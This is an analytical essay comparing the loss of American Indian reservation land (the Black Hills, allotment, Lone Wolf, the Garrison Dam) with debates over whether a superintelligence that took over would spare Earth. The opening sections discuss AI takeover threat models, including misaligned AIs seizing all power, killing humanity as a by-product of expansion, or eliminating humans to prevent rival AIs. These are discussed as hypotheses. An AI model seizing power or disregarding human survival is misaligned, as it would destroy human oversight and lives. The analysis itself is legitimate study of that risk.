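# Would an expanding AI economy leave room for humans? Resource costs and the history of shrinking reservations

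## When an enclave survives and when it is taken

American Indian reservations are a well-known case of a weaker people keeping land inside a society that could overpower them. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *What is a federal Indian reservation?* defines a reservation as land reserved for a tribe or tribes as "permanent tribal homelands", with the federal government holding the title in trust. The United States administers about 326 such areas today. Despite the word "permanent", tribes lost most of their land between 1887 and 1934, after outsiders had found uses for it. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect humans to lose Earth in the same way if far more capable machines come to run the economy around it.

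Other writers reply that the comparison fails because Earth is such a small part of what the machines could use. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates in its *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. If so, even a weak preference for keeping people alive might be enough for them to do so.

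Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that gains from trade did not guarantee that Europeans would do best by leaving Native Americans their land: "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on." He is comparing two uses of the same land, and the comparison also applies to sunlight.

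### The terms of the dispute

A superintelligence is an AI, or a group of AIs, far more capable than humans. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill they introduced in September 2026, defines the term to include systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The argument about Earth concerns far more capable machines that could surround the Sun with solar collectors.

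One common definition of "misaligned" settles part of the argument in advance. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, takes it to mean that the AI gives zero weight to human welfare. Under Greenblatt's looser definition, the AI ends up egregiously violating its developer's intentions, and no other group of humans controls it. An AI like that might still care about people a little. Whether it would is a main point of disagreement between the two sides, so the looser definition is better.

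Greenblatt defines an AI takeover as misaligned AIs gaining effectively all power over the world, excluding cases where they acquire that power by paying humans for it and largely keep their side of the deal. This definition leaves open whether anyone survives.

The last term is opportunity cost, which the economist David Henderson defines as the value of a resource's best alternative use. In his example, a student's year at college costs $12,000 in tuition and subsidy, plus the $20,000 the student could have earned by working, which never appears on a bill. Leaving a valley to a tribe, or a patch of sunlight to Earth, also has an opportunity cost, even if nobody spends anything.

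### The condition

An enclave is territory left to a group that lacks the power to defend it against the surrounding society. It lasts as long as

V + K ≥ R

where R is what the powerful would gain by taking it, V is the value they place on leaving it where it is, and K is what taking it would cost them. R is the opportunity cost of restraint. V covers sympathy and the wish to keep a promise, and also anything useful that the people inside supply. K covers soldiers, lawsuits, retaliation and purchase money.

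All three are values to the party that decides. The land's value to the people living on it affects the decision only if it makes them fight harder, which raises K, or wins the sympathy of somebody powerful, which raises V.

In an invented example, a tribe lives in a valley, and the neighboring government gains $3 million a year from leaving it alone. The government buys horses there, and some of its voters would be ashamed to break a treaty. Taking the valley would cost the government $5 million a year in troops and litigation.

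| Best outside use of the valley | R | V | K | V + K − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough grazing | 2 | 3 | 5 | +6 |
| Wheat, once a railway arrives | 7 | 3 | 5 | +1 |
| Copper, once prospectors find ore | 20 | 3 | 5 | −12 |

The tribe loses the valley in the copper years because the cost of honouring the treaty has risen from 2 to 20. The treaty's wording is the same, and the tribe is no less liked and no easier to defeat than before. Someone who had watched only the grazing and wheat years would have seen the government keep its word, and might well have attributed that to its good character.

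V can also change. If the country's income is 3,000, the 3 it gets from restraint is a thousandth of that. If income grows tenfold and the country still gives up a thousandth for the tribe's sake, V rises to 30 and the valley survives despite the copper. Optimists about Earth reason in roughly this way. They expect an AI's wealth to grow enormously while Earth stays the same size, so a willingness to spend even a tiny fixed share of that wealth would eventually cover the cost of sparing Earth many times over. Pessimists doubt there would be any such share.

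### What moves K and V

K, the cost of the cheapest way of taking, can fall without anyone noticing much. Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994) models the choice settlers faced between fighting for Indian land and bargaining for it. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the paper, treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830, and warfare took over as the frontier moved west. Shawn Regan's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, in The American Conservative, retells the model and says that perhaps the most important change was the standing army that followed the Civil War, which made fighting much cheaper. Settlers also gained land during the earlier, more peaceful decades, when treaties were the cheapest way to take it.

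The stronger side can also lower K deliberately. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, add two moves before the bargaining. Settlers choose a level of violence, which includes threats and settlement that disrupts food supplies and spreads disease. The Indigenous people choose how hard to resist. The settler government then makes an offer, and a refusal means war. In this model, settlers use violence early to pay less later, so a signed sale is poor evidence of consent. Outside activism that makes resistance easier reduces the violence and raises the payment.

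V can rest on usefulness alone, without any sympathy, and Thompson builds a hopeful case on that. Suppose a superintelligence has no rivals and people cannot flee. It could seize everything they produce this year, worth S, and then collect only s a year from people who no longer have a reason to work. Or it could tax them and collect T every year. Thompson shows that it prefers the tax when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

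where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to next year's income relative to this year's. With S at 100, T at 60 and s at 20, it taxes as long as δ is at least one half. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient, and concludes that it would behave like a rational autocrat instead of a ravager.

Thompson's argument is weak because it omits an option. The dominant AI can trade, tax or steal, but it cannot clear people off the land and put something else there, which is the option Yudkowsky's remark is about. If machines on the same land would yield 90 a year, the AI would give up 60 to get 90, so its patience would no longer protect anyone.

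*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models an AI that no longer needs anything from humans and doesn't care about them, so V is zero. Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. Humans need a share x to live as well as they did before AI, and if bargaining fails they can do damage equal to a fraction γ of everything the AI could produce. Mohseni proves that a division can leave humans better off than before and still be better for the AI than conflict if and only if x < γ. This is the condition above with only K protecting the enclave, though living as well as before is a stricter requirement than staying alive.

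Both numbers shrink as AI improves. In the version Mohseni uses for calculations, x is 1/s, where s is how many times more productive AI has made resources in human hands. If AI makes them a thousand times more productive, humans need only a thousandth of the total. But suppose humans could once have destroyed a tenth of the AI's output. If that output has also grown a thousandfold and their capacity for damage has stayed the same, they can now destroy only a ten-thousandth, which is too little. Mohseni assumes rather than derives that γ falls as capability rises, but human capacity for damage seems unlikely to keep pace with such an economy.

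After a takeover, K is close to zero, more or less by definition, but it matters more during the takeover. John Clark Levin, answering Greenblatt in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, argues that people would fight back, and that they are unlikely to die passively as a by-product of industrial growth unless they lose all power almost instantly. But being a threat could also put people in danger. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a humanity able to build one superintelligence might build another, which gives the first a reason to remove humanity. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, thinks an advanced civilisation could guard against this for much less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, the threat people pose adds little to either R or K.

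The outcome then depends almost entirely on V, and the two camps disagree about it less than they seem to. If V and K are both zero, any gain above zero is enough for the enclave to fall. Soares makes this point when he says that an indifferent AI can harvest the biosphere as well as the Sun. Greenblatt agrees that AIs with all the power would end up killing everyone if they had no motive to keep humans alive, either their own or supplied by someone who pays them. Yudkowsky says that his argument refutes one specific claim, that the size of the solar system makes people safe even if the AI cares nothing for them, and he is right about that. Greenblatt and Christiano argue instead that the AI might well care slightly, and that this could be enough to keep people safe.

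### Three meanings of "small"

Whether slight caring is enough depends on how small R is, and people use "small" in at least three ways here.

One is R as a share of everything, and estimates of it are surprisingly close. Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. Yudkowsky puts the sunlight that reaches Earth at about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky is dividing by the output of one star and Greenblatt by everything the AIs could ever reach, but nobody in this argument thinks the fraction is large.

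R can be a minute share and still be large in absolute terms. If the reachable resources come to billions of galaxies, a billionth of them is at least a galaxy or so. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. Earth's fraction of that is about $77. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 merely because he would hardly miss it, since the money buys as much for him as for anyone else. Absolute size matters most if the AI would give up only a fixed amount for people's sake, such as a certain number of stars. If it instead sets aside a fixed share of its wealth, only the fraction matters.

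How much R matters also depends on who would do the taking. The copper in the valley was worth 20 a year, less than 1% of the country's income of 3,000. For a mining company worth 10, that is twice its entire value every year, and the company will lobby, bribe or trespass to get it. Christiano sees the same gap among AIs. AI society as a whole gains almost nothing in the long run if everyone expands a couple of days sooner, but a single AI that gets a couple of days ahead of its rivals may end up with a much larger share of the total. He thinks such conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doubts that these fights would last long, because he thinks one AI could pull decisively ahead. Greenblatt's billionth is what the AIs would give up in aggregate, and he lists an industrial race without coordination among the situations in which a small motivation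 would fail.

### What the history can show

Historical cases can show how a mechanism works. They cannot give a probability for AI.

Part of the problem is how cases are selected. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a January 2026 essay written with extensive help from AI, pairs thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong with cases where something similar has already done serious harm, including the British colonisation of Australia and the conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. The author chose these cases because they ended badly. They can show that such things happen, but not how often, because the essay doesn't count the weak groups that stronger neighbours left alone.

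A complete count would not fix this, because the quantities in the condition would be different for an AI. Settlers wanted land more than almost anything else, and the land they wanted was a large part of what they could hope to own. Earth would be a tiny part of an AI's holdings, which favours the optimists. But settlers and Indians were both human, and some settlers married into tribes, preached to them or argued their side in court. An AI might have no fellow feeling, which favours the pessimists. We can't use the record of reservations to weigh these differences against each other, but it can show in detail how R rose, who reduced K, and what happened to promises in the meantime.

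## How reservations lost land once outsiders wanted it

The Great Sioux Reservation, most of it in what is now South Dakota, lasted twenty-one years. Sioux forces led by Red Cloud had fought for two years to keep settlers off land that earlier treaties recognised as theirs, and the government created the reservation in 1868 as a concession to end the war. *The Diminishment of the Great Sioux Reservation* (Neville and Anderson, 2013) quotes a historian who calls this the only time the army gave in to a "hostile" Indian leader. In the terms used above, the cost of taking the land (K) was high, and the gain from taking it (R) was still mostly rumour.

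### Gold in the Black Hills

In *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court recounted the history of the Sioux reservation in detail. Under the Fort Laramie Treaty of April 1868, the reservation ran west from the Missouri River to the 104th meridian and north from the Nebraska border to the 46th parallel. The United States pledged it to the Sioux for their "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" and agreed that no later cession of the land would be valid unless three-fourths of the adult men signed.

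In the summer of 1874, Lieutenant Colonel George Armstrong Custer led nearly 1,000 soldiers and wagon drivers into the Black Hills, which were inside the reservation. By mid-August they had confirmed gold there. Newspapers across the country carried the story, and prospectors set out.

For a while the army kept the promise. In September 1874 General Philip Sheridan ordered his troops to stop prospectors by force, though he also said he would support settlement if Congress extinguished the Sioux's rights. The government now had to keep policing its own citizens on the Sioux's behalf, so it tried to buy or rent the Hills. A commission offered $6 million, or $400,000 a year in rent. The Sioux leaders knew about the gold and refused to sell for less than $70 million. In November 1875 Sheridan reported that President Grant had decided the army should stop resisting the miners, since resistance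 "only increased their desire". Grant wanted the decision kept confidential.

The government then made the Sioux much easier to defeat. In December 1875 the Commissioner of Indian Affairs ordered those who were hunting outside the reservation, as the treaty allowed, to return by the end of January or be treated as hostile. The severe winter made this impossible. The Sioux beat Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but the army took the weapons and horses of those who later surrendered, leaving them dependent on government rations. In August Congress voted to stop feeding the Sioux unless they gave up the Black Hills. A new commission arrived in September with an agreement already written. Only about 10% of the adult men signed it, but Congress enacted it in February 1877.

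So R rose and K fell within about two years, and the price reflected the fall in K. The government offered $6 million in 1875, then got the land in 1877 for a promise of rations. The Indian Claims Commission, which Congress set up in 1946 to hear tribal grievances, found no sign that anyone in Congress had compared the value of the rations with that of the Black Hills. The government's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that the 1877 act severed "some 7 million acres". The courts valued the Hills at $17.1 million in 1877 money. Neville and Anderson cite an estimate that a single mine there yielded about $1 billion in gold over the following century.

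The Sioux eventually won compensation. They could not sue until Congress passed a special law in 1920, and they lost in 1942. In 1975 the Court of Claims wrote that American history would probably never offer "a more ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings", but ruled that the 1942 judgment barred the claim for interest. Congress waived that bar in 1978. With interest at 5% a year, the award came to more than $105 million. But compensation that comes a century later, and only because a later Congress allows the lawsuit, adds very little to K when somebody is deciding whether to take the land.

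### The break-up of 1889

The next demand was for farmland and a railway. Bland, in *A History of the Sioux Agreement* (1888), traces it to the Chicago, Milwaukee and St. Paul Railroad, which had a charter for a line across the reservation to the Black Hills. Bland was campaigning against the break-up, so his account is partisan, but the commercial logic is easy to follow. A railway would carry far more traffic through farms and new towns than through Sioux pasture, and the company's associates could speculate in the town sites.

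In 1882 a federal commission asked the Sioux to give up about 11 million acres, roughly half of their remaining land, in exchange for 25,000 cows and 1,000 bulls, a price of at most nine cents an acre. A Senate committee later found that the commissioners had used threats and misrepresentation. It counted 430 signatures in a population of 28,000, and the agreement collapsed.

The three-fourths clause helped the Sioux somewhat here, delaying the break-up for about seven years, and the price rose. Under the U.S. Congress's *An act to divide a portion of the reservation of the Sioux* (1889), settlers would pay $1.25 an acre in the first three years, 75 cents in the next two and 50 cents after that. After ten years, the government would buy any unsold land at 50 cents an acre. The Sioux would also get a permanent fund of $3 million, but the government would recover that money and its other expenses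 from the land sales before adding anything more. At the lowest price, nine million acres would bring $4.5 million. That was still a poor price, but it was several times what the cattle had been worth, at least before the deductions.

The act would take effect only if the Sioux accepted it in the way the 1868 treaty required. A commission that included General George Crook went to seek their consent, according to President Benjamin Harrison. At Standing Rock, one of the agencies that distributed rations, about half the men over 18 signed under heavy pressure from the government's agent, according to North Dakota Studies' *Section 6*, part of a state history curriculum. *Section 6* puts the land opened to settlers at 9 million acres. Six separate reservations remained. General Nelson Miles, who had fought the Lakota, complained in a telegram that the government had "almost forced" the Indians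 to sign and had then paid them nothing, while they lived on half or two-thirds rations.

### Allotment

By 1889 Congress also had a general method for breaking up reservations. Gunn describes its original terms in *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)*. The president could have a reservation surveyed and divided without the tribe's agreement. Each head of a household got 160 acres, each single adult 80 and each child 40, or double those amounts where the land was fit only for grazing, while married women got no land. The government then negotiated to buy the remaining land, often for less than a dollar an acre, and sold it to homesteaders and companies.

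The surplus could easily be most of a reservation. For example, if a tribe of 400 families, each with two parents and three children, lived on 500,000 acres of farmland, each family would receive 160 + 3 × 40 = 280 acres. The tribe would keep 112,000 acres, and the other 388,000 would become surplus, whatever the tribe had been using them for. Congress could also change the allowance. In 1891 it treated all adults equally, including married women, and halved the plots.

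For twenty-five years the government held each plot in trust, so the owner could use it but not sell it, and the state could not tax it. The owner then received full title and lost both protections. North Dakota Studies' *Section 3* notes that many families had no money for property tax. They lost the land if they didn't pay. Others sold because they were poor. Farming was supposed to provide the money, but most of the plots were unsuitable for it, and Gunn notes that federal spending on farm equipment was often no more than $10 a person each year.

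The original trust barred owners from selling for twenty-five years, so the first full titles would have come in 1912. The Burke Act of 1906 let officials declare an individual owner "competent" and hand over the title immediately. They could also extend the trust for someone they judged incompetent. Neville and Anderson explain that a competent owner became free to sell and liable for property tax at the same time, and that most had never dealt with such a tax. The Office of Indian Affairs acknowledged that most of these owners wanted to sell at once.

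Gunn puts Indian landholdings at 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. Of those 48 million, 20 million were desert or semi-desert. Some sources, such as the National Library of Medicine's timeline entry *1887*, put the loss slightly lower, at more than 86 million acres, which would leave about 52 million. By either count, tribes and their members lost more than three-fifths of their land in 47 years.

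According to Gunn and FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, most of the lost land was surplus land. Neither gives an exact split, but Gunn's other numbers allow a check. Individuals received about 41 million acres under the Dawes Act. Even if they had lost all of them, the other 49 million of the 90 million acres lost must have been mostly surplus. Indians still held some of the plots in 1934, so the surplus share was probably larger. This check is rough because Congress allotted some reservations, such as those of the Cherokee and Creek, under other laws. Most of the loss therefore had nothing to do with how individual owners managed their plots.

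The land Indians kept was often in scattered pieces. John Collier, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, told Congress in 1934 that on many reservations Indian parcels were "mere islands within a sea of white-owned property". Inheritance law also kept dividing the plots among heirs, and Gunn reports that an heir's share is now often less than a hundredth of one allotment.

### The reformers who wanted this

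Some supporters of allotment thought it would save Indian land. Neville and Anderson describe reformers who saw how badly settlers wanted the reservations and hoped that at least the divided plots would stay in Indian hands. Their hope had some basis, because reservations depended on treaties, and the recent loss of the Black Hills had shown how little protection a treaty gave. A settler who ignored a tribe's boundary might still respect a neighbour's deed. The same concern led to the twenty-five-year ban on selling the plots.

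Others mainly wanted to change how Indians lived. Senator Henry Dawes of Massachusetts, who sponsored the act, told a meeting of reformers in 1885 that tribes owning land in common could not progress much further, because among them "there is no selfishness, which is at the bottom of civilization". Alice Fletcher, an anthropologist who organised the allotment of the Nez Perce reservation despite strong resistance from the tribe, called the act the Magna Carta of the Indians. Nebraska Studies' *Indian Land Under the Dawes Act of 1887* quotes a commissioner who said in 1890 that the settled policy was to "break up reservations, destroy tribal relations", and President Theodore Roosevelt, who in 1901 praised the act as "a mighty pulverizing engine".

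In 1881, Senator Henry Teller of Colorado correctly predicted that the policy would "despoil the Indians of their lands". He said its real aim was to open those lands to settlers, and that doing this in the name of humanity was "infinitely worse" than doing it out of greed.

The Sioux's sympathisers were split too. Bland's allies in the National Indian Defense Association lobbied against the bill to divide the reservation. Herbert Welsh of the Indian Rights Association supported it and told a House committee that the reservation must not stand much longer "like a wall of adamant blocking the progress of civilization". Dawes, who had sat on the committee that exposed the fraud of 1882, then introduced a bill to divide the reservation along the same lines.

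Welsh and Dawes seem to have been sincere, and Dawes had worked hard to expose a swindle. But they wanted Indians to become independent farmers, and a reservation held in common stood in the way. Their goodwill towards the people added nothing to V, the value that the powerful place on leaving an enclave where it is, and may have reduced it. Anyone who expects a slightly caring AI to spare humanity has to assume that it would care about people continuing to live as they choose, and wouldn't have its own plan for improving them.

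### Lone Wolf and the end of consent

The failed agreement of 1882 showed that a three-fourths clause could still give a tribe some bargaining power. Tribes lost most of that power in 1903, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*.

The case concerned the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache reservation in Oklahoma, where an 1867 treaty contained the same clause. In 1892, 456 men signed an agreement to take allotments and sell the surplus land for $2 million. The government's negotiators estimated the surplus at 2.15 million acres of farm and grazing land, which made the price about 93 cents an acre. The government's Indian agent certified that the tribes had 562 adult men, so 456 signatures were enough. A payment roll from the following year contradicted his count. It listed 639 men aged 21 or over, which would leave the agreement 23 signatures short. If men aged 18 or over counted,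 the total was 725 and the agreement was 87 short. The Indians also said that interpreters had promised them $2.50 an acre.

In 1899 a council of 571 men asked Congress not to ratify the agreement. They argued that crops were too unreliable on their land, so anyone living there would have to raise cattle, and the allotments were too small for that. Congress ratified it anyway in June 1900, through an amendment to a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho. Congress did set aside 480,000 acres of grazing land for the tribes to use in common.

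Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued and lost. The Court held that Congress had full authority over tribal property and could override a treaty. It would not look into the alleged fraud or the missing signatures, which it considered matters for Congress alone. It presumed that Congress had acted in "perfect good faith" and described the forced sale as "a mere change in the form of investment". It said that if the tribes had been injured, they should ask Congress for help.

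This lowered K. Under a three-fourths clause, the government had to send commissioners, wait for signatures and sometimes improve its offer when too few people signed. After 1903, a vote in Congress was enough to take land. Neville and Anderson record that the government sold surplus land on the Sioux reservations west of the Missouri between 1904 and 1915.

Part of the change came before 1903. Congress had already ignored a three-fourths clause in 1877, and the president opened the surplus land on the Kiowa reservation to settlers in August 1901, while Lone Wolf's appeal was still pending. The 1903 ruling removed the risk that a court might later stop such a sale. In the 1980 Sioux case, the U.S. Supreme Court restored part of the cost of taking land. It refused to presume good faith and upheld a test of whether Congress made a real effort to pay full value. A tribe can now get money for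 a taking that fails the test, but the test gives it no power to refuse the taking.

### The Garrison Dam

Congress stopped allotment in 1934 and extended the trust on existing plots indefinitely. This stopped plots held in trust from being lost through private sale or unpaid tax, but the government could still take land for public works.

The Fort Berthold reservation in North Dakota belongs to the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara, known together as the Three Affiliated Tribes. It had already shrunk from 12.5 million acres in 1851 to about 640,000 by 1910, according to Cultural Survival's *For the Taking*. By the 1920s the tribes were competing successfully in the state's cattle business on the land that remained. They relied on the wooded bottomlands beside the Missouri for good soil, timber, game and winter shelter for their herds.

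In the Flood Control Act of 1944, Congress approved a system of dams on the Missouri to control floods and generate power. It considered two plans, one by Colonel Lewis Pick of the Army Corps of Engineers and one by W. Glenn Sloan. While Sloan's surveys suggested that mostly white settlements would be flooded, white residents joined the tribes in opposing the dams. Congress then accepted a combined plan that put the water on tribal land, against Sloan's advice, and the tribes lost most of that support. Prairie Public's *Bottomlands Relocation* (2021) reports that the Corps changed the project's specifications to protect the town of Williston but made no such change for the tribes. The engineers had some freedom about where the water went, and they used it to protect people whom it would have been politically difficult to flood.

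Construction of the dam began in the spring of 1946, before any settlement with the tribes. In 1948 the tribal chairman, George Gillette, signed a contract in tears, saying it was tearing the tribes' treaty and constitution "to shreds". Congress authorised payment in October 1949. It paid $12,605,625 for 152,360 acres that the tribes had valued at $21,981,000, according to *Indian Issues* (1991), a review by GAO, the federal audit office. About $5.1 million of the payment covered land, buildings and the cost of moving people and graves. The other $7.5 million covered everything else, including burial grounds and a claim to a homeland, for which no market price existed. Of the tribes' 991 adults, 525 voted in 1950 to accept. GAO found evidence that the tribes accepted because they feared getting less if they held out, and thought the half-built dam may also have influenced them.

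The reservoir covered about a quarter of the reservation, including the land where most people lived. Three hundred of 356 families had to leave. *N.D. tribe asks Congress to fulfill 50-year-old promise* (2003) puts the number displaced at 1,700 people, or 80% of the tribe's members, and says the dam was dedicated on June 11, 1953. The families moved up to the prairie, where the well water was so alkaline that some was unfit for animals. By 1967, 81% of the people were carrying water half a mile or more. Fort Berthold lost more land to the Missouri dams than any other reservation. GAO told Congress in 2007 that the dams' reservoirs had flooded more than 350,000 acres on seven reservations.

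### What the cases share and where they differ

| Land | New use | Who wanted it | Legal route | Acres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hills, 1877 | Gold | Miners and settlers | Act of Congress, with 10% of men signing | About 7 million |
| Rest of the Great Sioux Reservation, 1889 | Farms, railway, towns | Railroad, settlers, land speculators | Act of Congress, subject to tribal acceptance | About 9 million |
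| Kiowa, Comanche and Apache surplus, 1901 | Farms and ranches | Settlers | Allotment agreement that Congress ratified over protest | About 2 million |
| Fort Berthold bottomlands, 1949 | Flood control and power | Army Corps of Engineers, towns downstream | Flood Control Act, then a contract and payment | 152,360 |

In three of the four cases, outsiders acted before the law was settled. Miners were digging in the Black Hills before the act of 1877, settlers could claim Kiowa land before the Supreme Court had ruled, and the Corps had been building for three years before Congress authorised any payment. By then, a tribe that refused could expect to lose the land anyway and perhaps get less for it. The exception is the break-up of 1889, where the government still had to collect signatures first. It is also the case where the tribe's resistance raised the price.

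The gain from taking reservation land varied enormously. The Black Hills held one of the richest gold deposits in the country, but Congress expected so little demand for some of the Sioux land it opened in 1889 that it arranged to buy whatever went unsold at 50 cents an acre. Nationally, reservations lost far more ordinary farmland than gold land. Once Congress could take land cheaply and few powerful people saw any point in a reservation, modest demand was enough for the land to be taken. This counts against the idea that an enclave is safe as long as nobody finds anything special in it.

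The dam was a more limited kind of taking. Governments also flood valleys where non-Native people live, and the payment, though inadequate, came within a few years instead of a century. The Corps needed one stretch of river and had no general policy of dissolving the reservation. Allotment was a general policy of dissolving reservations, and it applied to most tribes whether or not anyone had a plan for their land.

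Tribes have occasionally regained land. In 1984 Congress authorised the Corps to return any land at Fort Berthold that the dam project no longer needed. The transfer did not happen until 2016, thirty-two years later, according to the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Interior Department and Army Corps Announce Restoration of Tribal Lands* (2016). It covered 24,959 acres, mostly undeveloped grassland above the reservoir's highest flood level.

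## Whether valuable land was taken first, and where enclaves held

The Black Hills and Fort Berthold are hand-picked cases, so they can't show that opportunity cost (R) drove the losses in general. Testing that requires a comparison that also includes reservations that were never broken up. If R mattered, the government should have targeted good land sooner than poor land. It generally did, but the tribes' falling ability to resist (K) seems to have mattered at least as much.

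### Good farmland went earlier

Leonard Carlson, an economic historian at Emory University, pioneered the statistical work on when the government allotted each reservation. Sutton (1981), reviewing Carlson's book *Indians, Bureaucrats, and Land*, describes two rival explanations for the timing. In the "guardianship" model, officials manage tribal land for the tribes' own good. In the "demand for allotment" model, officials give way to ranchers, farmers and merchants who hope to buy or lease the plots cheaply.

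Carlson found that allotment came earlier in states with more rain and faster population growth, which fits the demand model. The Indian bureau tried to delay many allotments but gave in to pressure. According to his profile page, *Leonard A. Carlson*, the government often chose reservations for allotment when that suited the surrounding white farmers, whether or not the Indians wanted it.

Tribes with more experience of markets tended to face allotment earlier, which fits either model. A conscientious guardian might have started with them because they seemed readier for private property, but they may also have been the tribes with the most settlers nearby. State averages are also crude, since a rainy state can contain a reservation that is mostly rock.

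Leonard, Parker and Anderson (2017) compared reservations by overlaying rainfall and soil data on an 1885 map of their boundaries. They counted land as prime if it got at least 15 inches of rain between March and August and scored at least 13 on a 0-to-20 soil scale. Outside reservations, this measure accounts for about 40% of the variation in farm values between counties.

A study of 142 reservations estimates that allotment would start about 26 years sooner on a reservation made up entirely of prime land than on one with none. In any given year, the all-prime reservation was about twice as likely to be allotted next. Few reservations were at either extreme, and the average one was 24% prime. By the same estimate, an extra ten percentage points of prime land brought allotment forward by less than three years. Nearby railways and deposits of gold and silver also brought it forward.

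It is less certain that prime land made the government more likely to allot a reservation at all. Without controls, a reservation made up entirely of prime land was 43 percentage points more likely to be allotted than one with none. The difference drops to about 21 points, and is only marginally significant, once the economists control for railways, the growth of neighbouring counties, location and other factors. Some of the apparent effect of soil probably comes from having settlers nearby. That is still opportunity cost, since a railway makes the same field worth more, but it means that soil quality alone is a poor measure of R.

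The economists also use modern ownership records for 110 reservations, which measure land loss more directly than the date of the first allotment does. Going from no prime land to all prime land lowers the share the tribe owns today by about 35 percentage points and raises the share under full private title by about 50. Some of those private owners are Indians, so the second number overstates what outsiders got.

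All these numbers come from a preliminary draft, and the final ones may differ. The published version, *Land quality, land rights, and indigenous poverty* (Leonard, Parker and Anderson, 2020), also concludes that the government promoted land titles and non-Indian settlement where the land was good.

### Neighbouring plots

Land quality had much less influence on what happened to individual plots after allotment. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, matched 68,557 plots of 160 acres to soil data. About 26,000 of them had passed into full title by 1934, and the rest were still in trust. The full-title plots had better soil, but the gap depends heavily on which plots are compared:

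| Plots compared | Average soil advantage of full-title plots (scale of 0 to 21) |
|---|---|
| All plots together | 1.90 |
| Plots in the same 6-by-6-mile township | 0.44 |
| Plots in the same 3-by-3-mile area | 0.23 |
| Plots in the same 2-by-2-mile area | 0.03 |

The last gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so officials don't seem to have released the best fields in a neighbourhood first. The date of allotment mattered more. Owners who got their plots early had more time to finish the trust period before Congress ended allotment, and each year's delay cut the chance of full title by 1.8 percentage points. *Bureaucratic discretion in policy implementation* found that the preferences of individual local agents also had a statistically important effect on how allotment worked out, which added an element of chance.

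R influenced where the process started, but much of the loss after that depended on timing and on who ran the local office. The study can't show how much land outsiders ended up with, because a full title only made a sale possible. It also leaves out Oklahoma and all surplus land, and surplus land made up most of the national loss.

### Why surviving reservations lie on poor land

In *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, Farrell, Burow and colleagues (2021) compared the earliest documented territory of each tribe in the contiguous United States with the land it has now. The total area is 93.9% smaller, and 42.1% of the historical tribes have no recognised land.

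The area figures are rough. The historical map uses whole counties, so a tribe recorded in only one corner of a county is credited with all of it, which exaggerates the loss. The modern map includes all land within reservation boundaries and similar areas in Oklahoma, even land that outsiders own, which understates the loss.

Present-day tribal lands are 19% less likely to lie over oil and gas basins than the historical lands were. They also get 23% less rain and have nearly two more days a year above 100°F. But they are lower and less rugged, which helps farming, and their soil contains about as much organic carbon. Farrell and colleagues call the results for agriculture mixed.

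This is weak evidence that settlers took valuable land first. The oil result can't reflect what settlers wanted in the early removals, since the oldest well in the data dates from 1859 and many tribes had already moved by then. Surviving reservations may also be on poor land either because the government took the good reservations and left the bad ones, or because it put tribes on bad land to begin with, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

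Suppose the government moves 90 tribes to the desert, leaves 10 on good farmland, and then abolishes half of the reservations by lottery. About 45 of the 50 that survive will be in the desert. Land quality played no part in the lottery, but a later visitor might conclude that officials had seized the farmland and spared the desert.

Something like the first step did happen. Leonard and colleagues cite earlier work by Dippel, which found that the government forced tribes onto land it believed had no gold or silver. Their own study avoids most of this problem because it starts from the 1885 map and compares only reservations that already existed then. A smaller problem is that a tribe that still had prime land in 1885 may have kept it because it was unusually strong or had powerful friends. Such a tribe would probably also have held off allotment for longer, which would make the estimate of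 26 years too low.

Both explanations rely on opportunity cost, but they differ on how secure an enclave is. If the government has repeatedly left alone a reservation that settlers wanted, something besides low value must be protecting it. A reservation that the government placed on worthless land may be protected only until someone finds a use for the land.

### The part that weakness played

Rain and soil on the Great Plains changed little between 1850 and 1890, so they can't explain the timing of the great losses. Railways raised R in those years, and K fell sharply. *Late Homesteading* (Allen and Leonard, 2024) cites Arthur Spirling's analysis of about six hundred treaties, which found that the terms became harsher as American power grew. Allen and Leonard interpret this and earlier work as evidence that relative military strength and politics, rather than farm quality, drove the takings.

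That seems to contradict the finding about prime land, though Bryan Leonard is an author of both papers. Both results could be true, because military strength may have determined when the government could take land cheaply, while land values helped determine which land it took first.

Allen and Leonard's own evidence concerns the courts, the remaining source of K after the tribes had lost the wars. Of the 1.27 million homesteads in their data for sixteen western states, 63% date from after 1895, when the frontier had supposedly closed. A homesteader paid little or nothing for the land but had to live on it, normally for five years. Allen and Leonard argue that the government kept homesteading going partly because settlers made a taking hard to reverse. If a tribe later won in court, it would get money rather than the land, because settlers were now farming it.

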